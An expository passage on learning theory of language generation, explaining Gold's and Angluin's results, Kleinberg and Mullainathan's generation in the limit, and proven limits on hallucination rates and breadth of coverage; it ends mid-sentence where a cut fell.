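# Learning-theoretic lower bounds on undesired outputs from generative models

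## What a lower bound on undesired outputs says

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. Generative models sometimes produce undesired outputs, such as an invented court case, a wrong date of birth or instructions for making a poison. Developers measure how often this happens and try to reduce the rate. Learning theorists, who study what programs can learn from examples, ask how low that rate could go for any model. A lower bound on undesired outputs is a proven limit below which the rate cannot fall.

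The theory grew out of two lines of work. The first began in 1967, when E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could identify an unknown language from example sentences. In 1980 Dana Angluin determined exactly when this is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setup but required the learner only to produce new valid sentences. The second line is statistical and includes *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which derives a minimum rate of false statements from how often facts occur in the training data.

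### Models, prompts and undesired sets

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. Given a prompt $c$, it produces the response $r$ with probability $p(r \mid c)$. The undesired responses to that prompt form a set, $U_c$, and the model's error rate on the prompt is the total probability it gives to that set:

$$\mathrm{err}(c) = \sum_{r \in U_c} p(r \mid c).$$

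If prompts arrive at random, with prompt $c$ having probability $\mu(c)$, the overall error rate is the average $\mathrm{err}(\mu) = \sum_c \mu(c)\,\mathrm{err}(c)$.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a birthday as its example. The prompt asks for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knows it. The possible responses are 365 dates and "I don't know". One date is correct and "I don't know" is acceptable, so $U_c$ contains the other 364 dates. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

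Most of the theory concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, but the definitions do not depend on falsehood. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) fix a set of acceptable outputs for each prompt and count everything else as an error. Someone worried about weapons recipes can put those in $U_c$ instead of falsehoods, and any proof that uses only membership in the set still works. However, every output must be either in the set or outside it, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) concede in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate.

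### Four promises about errors

"This model does not misbehave" can mean at least four things.

- An absolute promise: the model never produces an undesired output, so $\mathrm{err}(c) = 0$ for every prompt.
- An eventual promise: the model keeps learning from new examples, and after some finite time it produces no more undesired outputs.
- An average promise: on a stated distribution of prompts, the error rate is at most a stated number, $\mathrm{err}(\mu) \le \varepsilon$.
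- A per-prompt promise: the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ on every single prompt, whoever chooses it.

The requirement that a model never produce an undesired output is easy to violate, and violating it may not matter. Kalai and Vempala point out that any model that gives every string a positive probability, as is common, will sometimes hallucinate. If the probability of hallucinating is tiny, nobody will ever see it happen, so they go on to bound the rate. Suzuki and colleagues stress that even errors on infinitely many prompts can be negligible. Suppose prompts of length $k$ arrive with total probability $2^{-k}$. A model that fails on every prompt longer than 20 characters fails on an infinite set, yet its error rate is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

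A guarantee on the average error rate over the prompt distribution $\mu$ allows errors to be concentrated on a few prompts. If the guaranteed rate is $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a service that answers a million prompts a day can produce about 1,000 undesired outputs a day. These may be scattered evenly, or they may all fall on one subject where the model is always wrong. At most a tenth of the prompts, weighted by $\mu$, can have an error rate of $10\varepsilon$ or more. But the guarantee may no longer hold once the mix of prompts changes, for instance because an attacker has found the bad subject. A per-prompt guarantee holds whichever prompt the attacker chooses, but it doesn't prevent repeated attempts from succeeding. With 1,000 independent tries at a rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one undesired output can still be 63%.

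Unlike the others, the eventual promise contains no number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use it to define success. Their learner sees a growing stream of valid strings and produces one string at each step. It succeeds if, from some step $t^*$ onward, every string it produces is valid and new. The step $t^*$ is never announced, and Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, note that it may depend on the unknown language and on the order of the examples.

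*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows by example how little this guarantees by any given round. Suppose every string is valid apart from a finite, unknown set of exceptions. Some learner meets the eventual guarantee for every such set. But for any number of rounds $T$, an opponent can show the learner $T$ valid examples and then choose a set of exceptions that contains none of those examples and all $T$ of the learner's outputs, so the learner can be wrong in every round so far without violating the guarantee.

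The time of the last error is also a poor guide to the number of errors. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) compares a generator that errs for a million steps with one that errs only once, at step one million. The last error comes at about the same time in both. One remedy is to count errors. Another is to bound the long-run fraction of steps at which the output is wrong, as *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) does. That fraction can be zero even if the errors never stop. A generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes about $\sqrt{t}$ errors by step $t$, so the fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero.

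### Two models that never err

Even an absolute guarantee against errors is easy to meet if the model has no other requirements. Kalai and colleagues describe one model that outputs "I don't know" for everything and another that repeats passages from its error-free training text. They also describe a slightly more useful model that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

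So no theorem can show that a model must err merely because it learned from examples. A lower bound on errors must also assume that the model meets some requirement that the trivial models fail, and this requirement varies greatly between results.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require novelty, meaning that each output must be a valid string that has not yet appeared among the examples. The repeating model fails immediately. The "I don't know" model fails once that string appears in the stream, as it eventually must if it is valid. Novelty also requires assuming that the language is infinite, since otherwise the learner would run out of new strings. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, set a stronger requirement called coverage, or breadth, under which the model must be able to produce all the valid strings it has not seen. They illustrate the need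 for this with a model whose only output is "I am a language model". Kalai and Vempala require calibration, which roughly means that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies.

The last common demand is that the model give an answer. This demand comes more from users and tests than from mathematics. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

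A lower bound therefore describes a trade-off between errors and some kind of usefulness. A developer can avoid the bound by giving up that usefulness, and whether doing so is reasonable depends on the product.

### Possible worlds and two kinds of examples

The lower bound also assumes that the learner does not know which language is the target language. In this theory, a language is a set of strings, here the set of valid outputs. The learner knows only a list of possible languages, called the candidate collection. Karbasi and colleagues suggest reading each candidate as a possible "world" and each string as a "statement", so that each world determines which statements are accurate.

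The list has to contain more than one world. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) observe in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that a single language is trivially learnable, because a learner can ignore the examples and always give the right answer.

One small collection is enough to illustrate much of the theory. Let positive whole numbers stand for statements, and let $E_n$ contain all the even numbers plus the first $n$ odd numbers:

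$$E_0 = \{2,4,6,8,\dots\},\quad E_1 = \{1,2,4,6,\dots\},\quad E_2 = \{1,2,3,4,6,\dots\}$$

and so on, together with one more language, $\mathbb{N}$, the set of all positive integers. Call this collection the running family. Even numbers are statements that hold in every world. An odd number holds in some worlds and not in others: 5 is valid in $E_3$ and undesired in $E_2$. In the world $\mathbb{N}$ nothing is undesired at all. Charikar and Pabbaraju use a close cousin in one of their proofs, with the integers from $-i$ upward for each $i$, plus the set of all integers. Both collections contain an endless chain of growing languages and also the language that the whole chain adds up to.

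What the learner can conclude depends on whether it gets only positive examples, which are strings shown as valid, or also negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. Gold studied both cases and, as Lange and colleagues recount, called a stream of positive examples that eventually lists every valid string a "text", and a stream that lists every string with its label an "informant".

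The difference is large in the running family. Suppose the learner has seen 2, 3 and 8 as positive examples. This excludes $E_0$ and $E_1$, which do not contain 3, but infinitely many worlds remain possible: $E_2$, $E_3$, every later $E_n$, and $\mathbb{N}$. More positive examples can exclude more of the small $E_n$, but no finite number of them can exclude $\mathbb{N}$ or the large $E_n$. If the learner also sees one negative example, that 7 is invalid, only $E_2$ and $E_3$ remain possible.

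Karbasi and colleagues compare positive examples to pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and negative examples to the human feedback that developers add afterwards. In the basic model with positive examples, the learner also isn't told whether its own outputs are correct, so it may err for a long time without any sign of it.

### How a lower bound binds every learner

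A toy theorem about the running family shows how such a bound arises. Suppose a learner has seen 1, 2, 4 and 6, all positive examples. Suppose also that it must meet a modest coverage requirement, giving 3 a probability of at least 10% whenever 3 is valid and has not yet appeared. The examples fit both $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the learner's probabilities depend only on what it has seen, so it gives 3 the same probability in both cases. That probability must be at least 10% because 3 is valid in $E_2$. But 3 is an undesired output in $E_1$, so every learner that meets the requirement has an error rate of at least 10% in $E_1$.

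More data of the same kind does not help. A billion even numbers would still fit both worlds, because valid examples alone cannot show that 3 is invalid. The argument also does not depend on neural networks, the number of parameters or computing time. The results in the literature are general for the same reason. Karbasi and colleagues place no limit on the learner's architecture or computing power, and Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis covers models that reason at length or search for documents.

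The binding force stops where the assumptions stop. One negative example, "3 is invalid", ends the toy argument. So does dropping the demand: a learner that sticks to unseen even numbers produces new valid strings forever, in every world, without a single error. The argument also needs an unkind order of examples, since in $E_2$ someone has to hold back the number 3. If examples came at random, its long absence would be evidence for $E_1$, and a demand that made allowance for such evidence would need a different proof. (For their own theorem, Karbasi and colleagues state that the result carries over to random data.)

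The toy theorem shows that for every learner there is some world in which it errs, but that world may not be the actual one. In $\mathbb{N}$, for example, no learner can err. Some bounds depend less on the worst case. In their theorem on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues draw the correct answers at random and prove that the bound holds with probability at least 99%.

The assumptions behind these bounds often seem unrealistically favourable. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are free of errors, independent of one another and drawn from a world that does not change. This makes a lower bound more convincing, because if errors are unavoidable with perfect data, they are unlikely to be avoidable with flawed data. The same reasoning applies only to simplifications that make the learner's task easier. Leaving out human feedback makes the task harder, so a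 bound proved without feedback does not automatically apply to a system that receives it. Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since developers can and do reduce it after pretraining, though this makes the model somewhat less well calibrated.

### Four questions for each result

Theorems with similar titles can differ on every one of these points, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

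1. What counts as undesired?
2. What does the learner see: positive examples only, negative ones too, or something more?
3. What else must the model do, besides avoiding errors?
4. Does the result yield a rate, or only the existence of an error?

In the toy theorem, the undesired outputs are the numbers outside the target language. The learner sees only positive examples and must give 3 a probability of at least 10% whenever 3 is valid and unseen. The theorem shows that the rate of undesired outputs is at least 10% for one particular language in the family. This rules out any guarantee across the whole family that the rate is below 10%, including a guarantee of no undesired outputs. It does not rule out a guarantee that the rate is at most 15%.

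## Producing valid strings without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a generator can produce valid strings without identifying the target language. Gold had shown more than half a century earlier, in 1967, that identifying the language can be impossible, even with unlimited examples and computing time, so a generator cannot always avoid undesired outputs by first identifying the language and then producing strings from it.

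### Gold's game

Gold's setting is a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks a target language from the candidate collection and lists its strings one at a time. It may use any order and repeat strings, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each example, the learner names one of the candidate languages, without being told whether its answer is correct. The learner identifies the target in the limit if all its answers are correct from some finite step onward.

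No learner can do this for every language in the running family. Suppose one could, and let the adversary play as follows:

1. List the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on until the learner names $E_0$. This has to happen, because if the adversary listed even numbers forever, the target would be $E_0$.
2. Reveal 1, then carry on with at least one more even number until the learner names $E_1$. This has to happen too, because the list could now be a list of $E_1$.
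3. Reveal 3 and wait for $E_2$, reveal 5 and wait for $E_3$, and so on without end.

The resulting list contains every positive integer, so the target is $\mathbb{N}$. But the learner named each of $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ while reading the list, and all those answers were wrong. Because it was wrong infinitely often, it does not identify $\mathbb{N}$.

Because the learner's answers depend only on the examples, the adversary can simulate the learner in advance and fix both the target and the order of the examples before the game begins, as Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) note in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*. The adversary therefore doesn't need to choose the target during play, which might seem like cheating.

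Gold's negative result covers much richer collections, including the regular languages (the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise). According to *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026), many people took such results as support for the "poverty of the stimulus" hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that nobody could learn a language from examples without strong innate biases.

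### Angluin's telltale sets

The difficulty in the running family comes from $\mathbb{N}$. Without it, a learner could always name the smallest $E_n$ that fits the examples, and its answer would stop changing once the last odd number in the target had appeared. But when the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the answer never stops changing.

In 1980 Angluin turned this observation into an exact condition for countable collections, those whose languages can be listed as $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$. A learner can identify every language in such a collection exactly when each language $L$ has a telltale, a finite set $T_L \subseteq L$ such that no language in the collection both contains $T_L$ and is a proper subset of $L$.

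A telltale protects the learner against naming too large a language, as Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. Once all of $T_L$ has appeared, the learner can safely name $L$. If $L$ is wrong, the target cannot be a proper subset of it, so a string outside $L$ will eventually appear and reveal the mistake. The learner can therefore name the first language on the list that fits the examples and whose telltale has appeared. Every wrong language ahead of the target is eventually ruled out, either because an example contradicts it or because its telltale never appears in full.

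In the running family, the first $n$ odd numbers are a telltale for $E_n$, since any candidate language that contains them also contains the rest of $E_n$. But $\mathbb{N}$ has no telltale, because every finite set has finitely many odd numbers and so lies inside some $E_n$, which is a proper subset of $\mathbb{N}$. For example, $\{2, 9, 14\}$ lies inside $E_5$. The family therefore fails Angluin's condition, in agreement with the adversary argument.

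### Generating without identifying

None of this matters if the learner only has to produce valid strings. In the running family, unseen even numbers are valid in every world, so a learner can output only those without knowing which world it is in.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan generalise this idea with the closure of a sample, which is the set of strings common to all candidate languages that fit the examples. The learner can always safely output an unseen string from the closure. Suppose the candidates are arithmetic progressions and the examples so far are 5 and 11. The learner can't tell whether the step is 6, 3, 2 or 1, or where the progression begins, but 17, 23 and 29 are valid in every case.

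However, the closure may contain nothing beyond the examples. Suppose each language consists of an arithmetic progression plus a finite set of unrelated integers. The examples might all come from the unrelated integers, so every unseen number is invalid in some candidate language. A learner can still succeed by taking the gap between the two largest numbers seen so far and adding it to the largest. It may make errors at first, but because there are only finitely many unrelated integers, the two largest numbers eventually both come from the progression, and the learner's outputs are valid from then on.

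This trick works for one collection, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every countable collection of infinite languages has a learner that generates in the limit. As in Gold's game, the learner receives only positive examples from an adversary and no feedback.

### The algorithm and why it works

A learner cannot rely on going down the list of languages, generating from $L_1$ until an example contradicts it, then from $L_2$, and so on. This strategy fails when a language that is too large comes before the target. Suppose the list for the running family begins with $\mathbb{N}$, the target is $E_0$, and the learner always outputs the smallest unseen number. No example can contradict $\mathbb{N}$, so the learner outputs 1 forever and is wrong every time.

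Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm prefers smaller languages. They call a language critical at a given step if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step $t$ the learner

1. considers only $L_1, \dots, L_t$,
2. finds the critical languages among them, and
3. outputs the first unseen string of the last critical language.

Here is a run on the running family, in the order $\mathbb{N}, E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$, when the target is $E_1$.

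| Step | New example | Languages considered | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $\mathbb{N}$ | $\mathbb{N}$ | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | $\mathbb{N}, E_0$ | $\mathbb{N}$ | 3 (error) |
| 3 | 4 | $\mathbb{N}, E_0, E_1$ | $E_1$ | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | $\mathbb{N}, E_0, E_1, E_2$ | $E_1$ | 8 |

At step 2, the example 1 has excluded $E_0$, so only $\mathbb{N}$ is left and the learner makes an error. At step 4, $E_2$ fits the examples but is not critical, because it is not a subset of $E_1$. The same is true of every later $E_n$, and the learner makes no more errors.

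In the proof for arbitrary lists, let $L_z$ be the target. Only finitely many languages come before it, and for each one that lacks a string in $L_z$, the adversary must eventually show such a string and so exclude that language. All earlier languages that still fit then contain $L_z$, which makes $L_z$ critical from that point on. Each critical language is a subset of the critical languages before it. So once $L_z$ is critical and $t \geq z$, the last critical language is $L_z$ or a subset of it, and everything the learner outputs is valid.

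The last critical language can keep changing forever. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and new odd numbers keep appearing, the learner above keeps moving to larger $E_n$. It is always wrong about the language, as Gold's argument requires, but it never produces an invalid string.

The algorithm as described must determine whether one infinite language is a subset of another, which a program may be unable to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan remove this requirement by putting all possible strings in a fixed order, comparing the languages only on the first $m$ of them, and increasing $m$ during the search for an output. As $m$ grows, a language that looked critical may stop looking critical. Each such change moves the learner to an earlier language on a list of length $t$, so at most $t-1$ changes can occur before it finds an output.

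The theorem also extends to prompts. At each step the adversary supplies a prompt, and the output must be a valid string that begins with it. The proof requires every candidate language to contain arbitrarily long continuations of the prompt. This excludes many factual questions. For example, the condition fails if a date is the only valid answer to a question about a birthday.

Generation is also possible without remembering all the examples. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, prove this for a learner that sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings instead of one, provided the adversary repeats each string only finitely often. They also note that the original algorithm's outputs may cover a vanishing fraction of the target language.

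### Not knowing when the errors have stopped

The theorem guarantees that errors stop, but the learner receives no sign that they have. Mansouri and colleagues contrast this with ordinary machine learning, where developers track validation metrics to decide when training is complete. They find that a learner can eventually announce, correctly, that its outputs are valid in every language that fits the examples, if and only if every target language contains a finite set of examples whose closure is infinite. The running family meets this condition before any example arrives.

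For some families of languages, a developer could have a system that no longer makes errors and still be unable to guarantee that. Suppose each language contains every positive integer except one, and the missing number is 7. A learner can treat the smallest unseen number as the missing one and output some other unseen number. Once 1 to 6 have appeared, it will never err again. But the examples seen so far can't show this, because 7 may be valid and not have appeared yet, and the missing number may be the one the learner is about to output.

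If the learner can ask whether a string is valid, a "no" for 7 settles the matter. But Mansouri and colleagues construct another collection in which a learner can identify the target from positive examples alone, yet cannot certify its outputs even if it asks such a question at every step.

The theorem also gives no useful error rate. A rate that depends on the amount of data requires replacing the adversary's order with something like random sampling. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) does this, and allows training data that includes strings from outside the candidate languages. Suppose two languages have no string in common, and half of all draws are a string $s$ that belongs to neither. With probability $2^{-n}$, all $n$ examples are $s$. The learner then has no information about which language is the target, so its output must be wrong for at least one of them.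 For collections of this general kind, the paper proves that for every learner there is a distribution on which its error is at least $e^{-2n}/4$ for infinitely many $n$. After ten examples this bound is about one in two billion, which is too small to affect any practical guarantee.

### Fixing the number of examples in advance

A guarantee is more useful if it includes the number of examples the learner needs. Li, Raman and Tewari distinguish three cases, according to what that number may depend on.

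- In uniform generation, one number works for the whole collection, whatever the target and the order of examples.
- In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the target but not on the order.
- In generation in the limit, the waiting time may depend on both.

They count distinct examples, since otherwise the adversary could repeat one string forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that every finite collection allows uniform generation. Let $m^*$ be the largest number of strings shared by any subset of the collection whose languages have only finitely many strings in common. After $m^*+1$ distinct examples, the languages that still fit share more than $m^*$ strings, so they share infinitely many. From then on the learner can output unseen strings from the closure. Identification allows no such bound, even for two languages. If one contains all strings and the other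 only those of even length, the adversary can show only even-length strings for arbitrarily long, during which the learner cannot tell which language is the target.

Li, Raman and Tewari extend this to infinite collections with a quantity they call the closure dimension, which is the largest number $d$ of distinct examples that fit at least one candidate language and still have a finite closure. If there is no largest number, the dimension is infinite. Uniform generation is possible exactly when the dimension is finite.

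For example, suppose two languages both contain the numbers 1 to 100, and one also contains all larger even numbers while the other contains all larger odd numbers. The closure dimension is 100. After the adversary has shown the numbers 1 to 100, any new output is missing from at least one of the two languages. The 101st distinct example must be a larger number, and its parity identifies the language. In general, $d+1$ distinct examples are always enough because their closure is infinite. However, $d$ examples are not always enough, because the adversary can choose $d$ examples whose closure contains nothing else, so any new string is missing from at least one language that fits them.

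A collection can contain one such pair of languages for every possible size of overlap. Its closure dimension is then infinite, because for any fixed number of examples, some pair has a larger overlap. Each target language still requires only a finite number of examples, so the collection allows non-uniform generation but not uniform generation.

Li, Raman and Tewari and, independently, Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that all countable collections allow non-uniform generation. The first $n$ languages on the list form a finite collection, so some number of distinct examples is enough to generate without error whichever of them is the target. The learner takes as many languages from the start of the list as its current number of distinct examples allows, and generates as if the target were among them. As examples accumulate, it eventually includes the target and from then on makes no errors,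 whatever order the examples came in. This improves on the original theorem, but Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no deterministic algorithm can do it for all countable collections if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language. Such checks are enough for generation in the limit.

Li, Raman and Tewari also point out that the two stronger notions have a practical advantage because neither requires the adversary to list the whole target. Once the learner has enough examples, it can treat its own outputs as further examples and continue generating indefinitely without supervision.

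### How large the number can be

A uniform bound could guarantee that a model makes no more errors after it sees $m$ distinct valid examples. Arenas and colleagues calculated how large $m$ must be for finite collections of familiar kinds of languages, and it is usually far too large to be practical.

One construction needs only two languages, both over an alphabet of symbols numbered 1 to 20. In one language, each odd-numbered symbol may occur at most once and each even-numbered symbol must occur at least once. The other language swaps the two rules. The languages share the strings that use every symbol exactly once, and there are $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of these. An adversary can show all of them before revealing anything about which language is the target. The rules are simple enough to fit in a description about 150 symbols long.

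Regular languages in general are worse. For any $\ell$ and $n$, Arenas and colleagues construct $2^\ell$ regular languages for which

$$2^{\,n^{2^\ell}}$$

examples are not enough, although a machine with a number of states proportional to $\ell n$ recognises each of them. With $\ell = 3$ and $n = 2$, that is eight languages and $2^{256}$ examples, or about $10^{77}$. Each language limits how often one particular block of symbols can occur before an alphabetically earlier block has to occur. The limits together allow only finitely many strings, but each added language multiplies the number of blocks that fit in a string by at least $n$.

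For context-free languages, which are generated by grammars like those that describe the syntax of programming languages, no algorithm can compute a sufficient $m$, even for two languages. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars whose languages share exactly $2^t$ strings if the program stops after $t$ steps. If $m$ examples were enough, the overlap would have to be smaller than $m$, so the program could only stop at a step $t$ with $2^t < m$. Computing $m$ and running the program for that long would therefore solve the halting problem. A sufficient $m$ exists for every pair of infinite languages, but it grows faster than any function of the grammars that a computer could calculate.

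These numbers apply when examples arrive in the least helpful order. In the 20-symbol case, the learner can identify the target language from a single string that uses symbol 2 twice. Mansouri and colleagues find the same for the regular languages behind the double-exponential bound, where one well-chosen example for each target is enough for the learner to certify its outputs. Memory is a smaller obstacle than data. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives regular-language learners whose memory use grows only polynomially with the number of states and the size of the alphabet. Arenas and colleagues rule out a practical bound that holds for every order of examples, but a much smaller bound may still be possible for random or carefully selected data.

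### Collections too large to list

Any collection whose languages all have finite descriptions, such as grammars or computer programs, is countable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore covers every language a developer could write down. Uncountable collections still matter because they show how much the learner relies on knowing the candidate languages.

If every infinite set of positive integers is a possible language, no learner can generate in the limit. At each step, the adversary shows a new number and looks at the learner's output. If the output has not already been shown, the adversary never shows it. The target language is the set of all numbers the adversary shows, so each output is either a repeat or invalid, and the learner fails at every step.

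Generation can also be easy for an uncountable collection of languages. If a language may contain any set of odd numbers but must contain all the even numbers, an unseen even number is always valid. Li, Raman and Tewari gave several conditions of this sort that make generation possible, but left open exactly which collections allow it.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition for generation in the limit in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, and checked the proof with the proof-checking software Lean. Their condition resembles Angluin's. Each language $L$ is assigned a finite set of its own strings, $T(L)$, as a witness. A language is active for a given sample if it fits the sample and its whole witness has appeared. Generation in the limit is possible exactly when witnesses can be chosen so that, at every finite sample, the active languages (if there are any)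 have infinitely many strings in common. The witnesses only have to ensure that the active languages share a supply of new strings, whereas Angluin's telltales have to guide the learner to a single language.

In one direction of the proof, the learner outputs an unseen string that belongs to every active language. Once its witness has appeared, the target language becomes active and stays active, so every output from then on is valid.

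For the other direction, Li, Han and colleagues start from any successful learner. They convert it into one that ignores the order of examples and never errs once a certain finite part of the target has appeared, and they use that finite part as the witness. If the active languages at some sample had only a finite set $C$ in common, the converted learner could be given $C$ itself as its sample. Its output would then have to be new and belong to every active language, which is impossible because $C$ already contains every string those languages share.

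One example is the collection of all sets that contain every even number or every odd number. A learner can check how far the examples cover the even numbers without a gap, starting from 2, and the odd numbers, starting from 1. It then outputs an unseen number of whichever kind has the longer run. If the target contains all the even numbers but lacks 7, the odd run can never get past 5, while the even run keeps growing. The learner may err until the even run is longer, which can take more time if the first missing odd number is larger. Li, Han and colleagues prove that each language in this collection has a finite witness, but that no single witness size is enough for all of them. For countable collections, a witness of one string always suffices, though the adversary can delay that string for an arbitrarily long time.

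For collections outside this boundary, no learner can guarantee that it will make only finitely many errors, but errors may still become rare. Panigrahi and colleagues construct one such collection for which the long-run fraction of errors can be zero.

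## Covering the whole language without errors

A generator that outputs only unseen even numbers never errs on the running family. But if the target is $\mathbb{N}$, it misses every odd number, half of the valid strings. To cover all of $\mathbb{N}$, a generator must also output odd numbers, and any odd number beyond the largest one shown so far is invalid for some possible target that still fits the examples.

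Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this tension in their own algorithm, which gives up more and more of the language as it eliminates errors. They left open whether another algorithm could avoid errors and still cover the language. Later papers call the first goal consistency or validity and the second breadth. A lack of breadth is often called mode collapse, a term first used for an earlier kind of generative model that kept repeating a few types of output.

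### Why exact coverage is impossible

Kalavasis and colleagues answered the question for most collections of interest, and the answer was no. In their setting, the examples are independent random draws from an unknown distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target language $K$ and to no others. After training on a sample $S$ of $n$ draws, the model $G_n$ has a support, $\mathrm{supp}(G_n)$, which is the set of strings it can output with positive probability. The two goals are:

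- consistency: $\Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S] \to 1$ as $n$ grows;
- breadth: $\Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S] \to 1$ as $n$ grows.

A learner that covers the whole language without errors ends up with a model that can output exactly the unseen valid strings. The theorem rules this out for any collection of languages that is not identifiable in the limit. It applies to models for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output. These include models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because a program can multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens and check whether the product is positive.

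For the running family, the adversary's strategy from Gold's game also rules out breadth. Take any learner whose model eventually cannot err, whatever the target. The adversary again lists even numbers, but this time it reveals the next odd number only when the model can output nothing but even numbers. The model must reach this state every time, because the target could be the smallest $E_n$ that fits the numbers listed so far, whose odd numbers have all appeared. But the target is $\mathbb{N}$, so at infinitely many steps the model cannot output any odd number, although infinitely many of them are valid and unseen.

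Kalavasis and colleagues prove the general case by turning a model with both properties into a learner that identifies the target. In the running family, the learner only needs to check whether the model can output the smallest odd number not yet shown. If it can, the learner guesses $\mathbb{N}$, and otherwise it guesses the smallest $E_n$ that fits. These guesses would eventually be correct for every target, which contradicts Gold's result.

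The theorem gives no lower bound on the error rate, because both definitions ignore how probable each string is. Consider a model that outputs an unseen even number with probability $1 - 10^{-9}$ and otherwise outputs an unseen odd number, with each one having positive probability. This model has breadth in every world and an error rate of at most one in a billion, but it still counts as inconsistent in every $E_n$. The theorem therefore rules out guaranteeing zero errors from a model that can give every valid answer, but not guaranteeing a very low error rate.

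### Random examples

Breadth remains impossible for these collections when the examples are drawn at random, but in this setting we can also study how fast a learner improves. A learner achieves the rate $e^{-n}$ if, for every distribution on a target language, its probability of failure after $n$ examples is at most $C e^{-cn}$, where the positive constants $C$ and $c$ may depend on the distribution.

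Kalavasis and colleagues achieve this rate for every countable collection when breadth is not required, and no learner can do better except on trivial collections. When breadth is required, they come arbitrarily close to this rate for identifiable collections. For all other collections, no learner of the kind they consider achieves any rate, because each has some distribution on which its probability of failure does not tend to zero.

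In the running family, a distribution on $\mathbb{N}$ can make the odd numbers so rare that the sample looks for a very long time as if it came from $E_0$, then from $E_1$, and so on. Without $\mathbb{N}$, the family is identifiable, and the learner can choose the smallest $E_n$ that fits the sample. Even then, an exponential rate can be slow. Suppose the target is $E_1$ and the number 1 has probability one in a million. After a million examples, there is a 37% chance that 1 has not appeared, in which case the model cannot output it. Since a developer does not know the probability of 1 in advance, they cannot tell from the rate how many examples are enough.

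### Weaker definitions of breadth

Exact breadth fails if the model omits a single valid string. Several weaker definitions allow some omissions or some errors.

| Definition | What the model may omit or get wrong | Which collections allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | Nothing | Identifiable ones |
| Unambiguous generation | Any number of strings, if its support differs from the target in fewer strings than from any other candidate | Identifiable ones |
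| Approximate breadth | It may omit finitely many valid strings | Those that meet a weaker form of Angluin's condition |
| Exhaustive generation | It may include finitely many invalid strings | Those that meet the same weaker condition |
| Infinite coverage | It may omit any valid strings, if infinitely many remain | All countable ones |

Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced exhaustive generation. At each step, the learner produces an endless list of the strings it would output from then on. Eventually, this list, the examples and the learner's earlier outputs must together contain the whole target language.

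The last column comes from *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), which also removed the earlier condition on the model. Its proof covers any property that a model can have for only one candidate language at a time, and shows that such properties are possible only for identifiable collections. Exact breadth is one example, since a set can't equal two different languages. Another is having a strictly lower hallucination rate on the target than on every other candidate.

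The weaker form of Angluin's condition allows a candidate that contains the telltale of $L$ to be a proper subset of $L$, provided it lacks only finitely many strings of $L$. For example, the collection containing $\mathbb{N}$ and every language that omits exactly one positive integer meets only this weaker condition. The earlier trick of avoiding the smallest unseen number achieves approximate breadth for this collection if the model can output all the other unseen numbers. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the model omits only one valid string at a time.

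However, the omitted string keeps changing when the target is $\mathbb{N}$. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the model's support must eventually stop changing, each of the first four definitions in the table requires an identifiable collection. The regular languages fail even the weaker condition, and so does the running family, because each $E_n$ lacks infinitely many odd numbers.

### Coverage as a fraction

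Infinite coverage accepts a model that outputs only powers of ten, while approximate breadth rejects one that omits every millionth string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, proposed a measure between these extremes. They put the target's strings in a fixed order, which might reflect importance, and ask what fraction of the first $N$ strings the learner covers. If $K_N$ is the set of the first $N$ strings in $K$ and $O$ is the set of valid strings that the learner ever outputs, then

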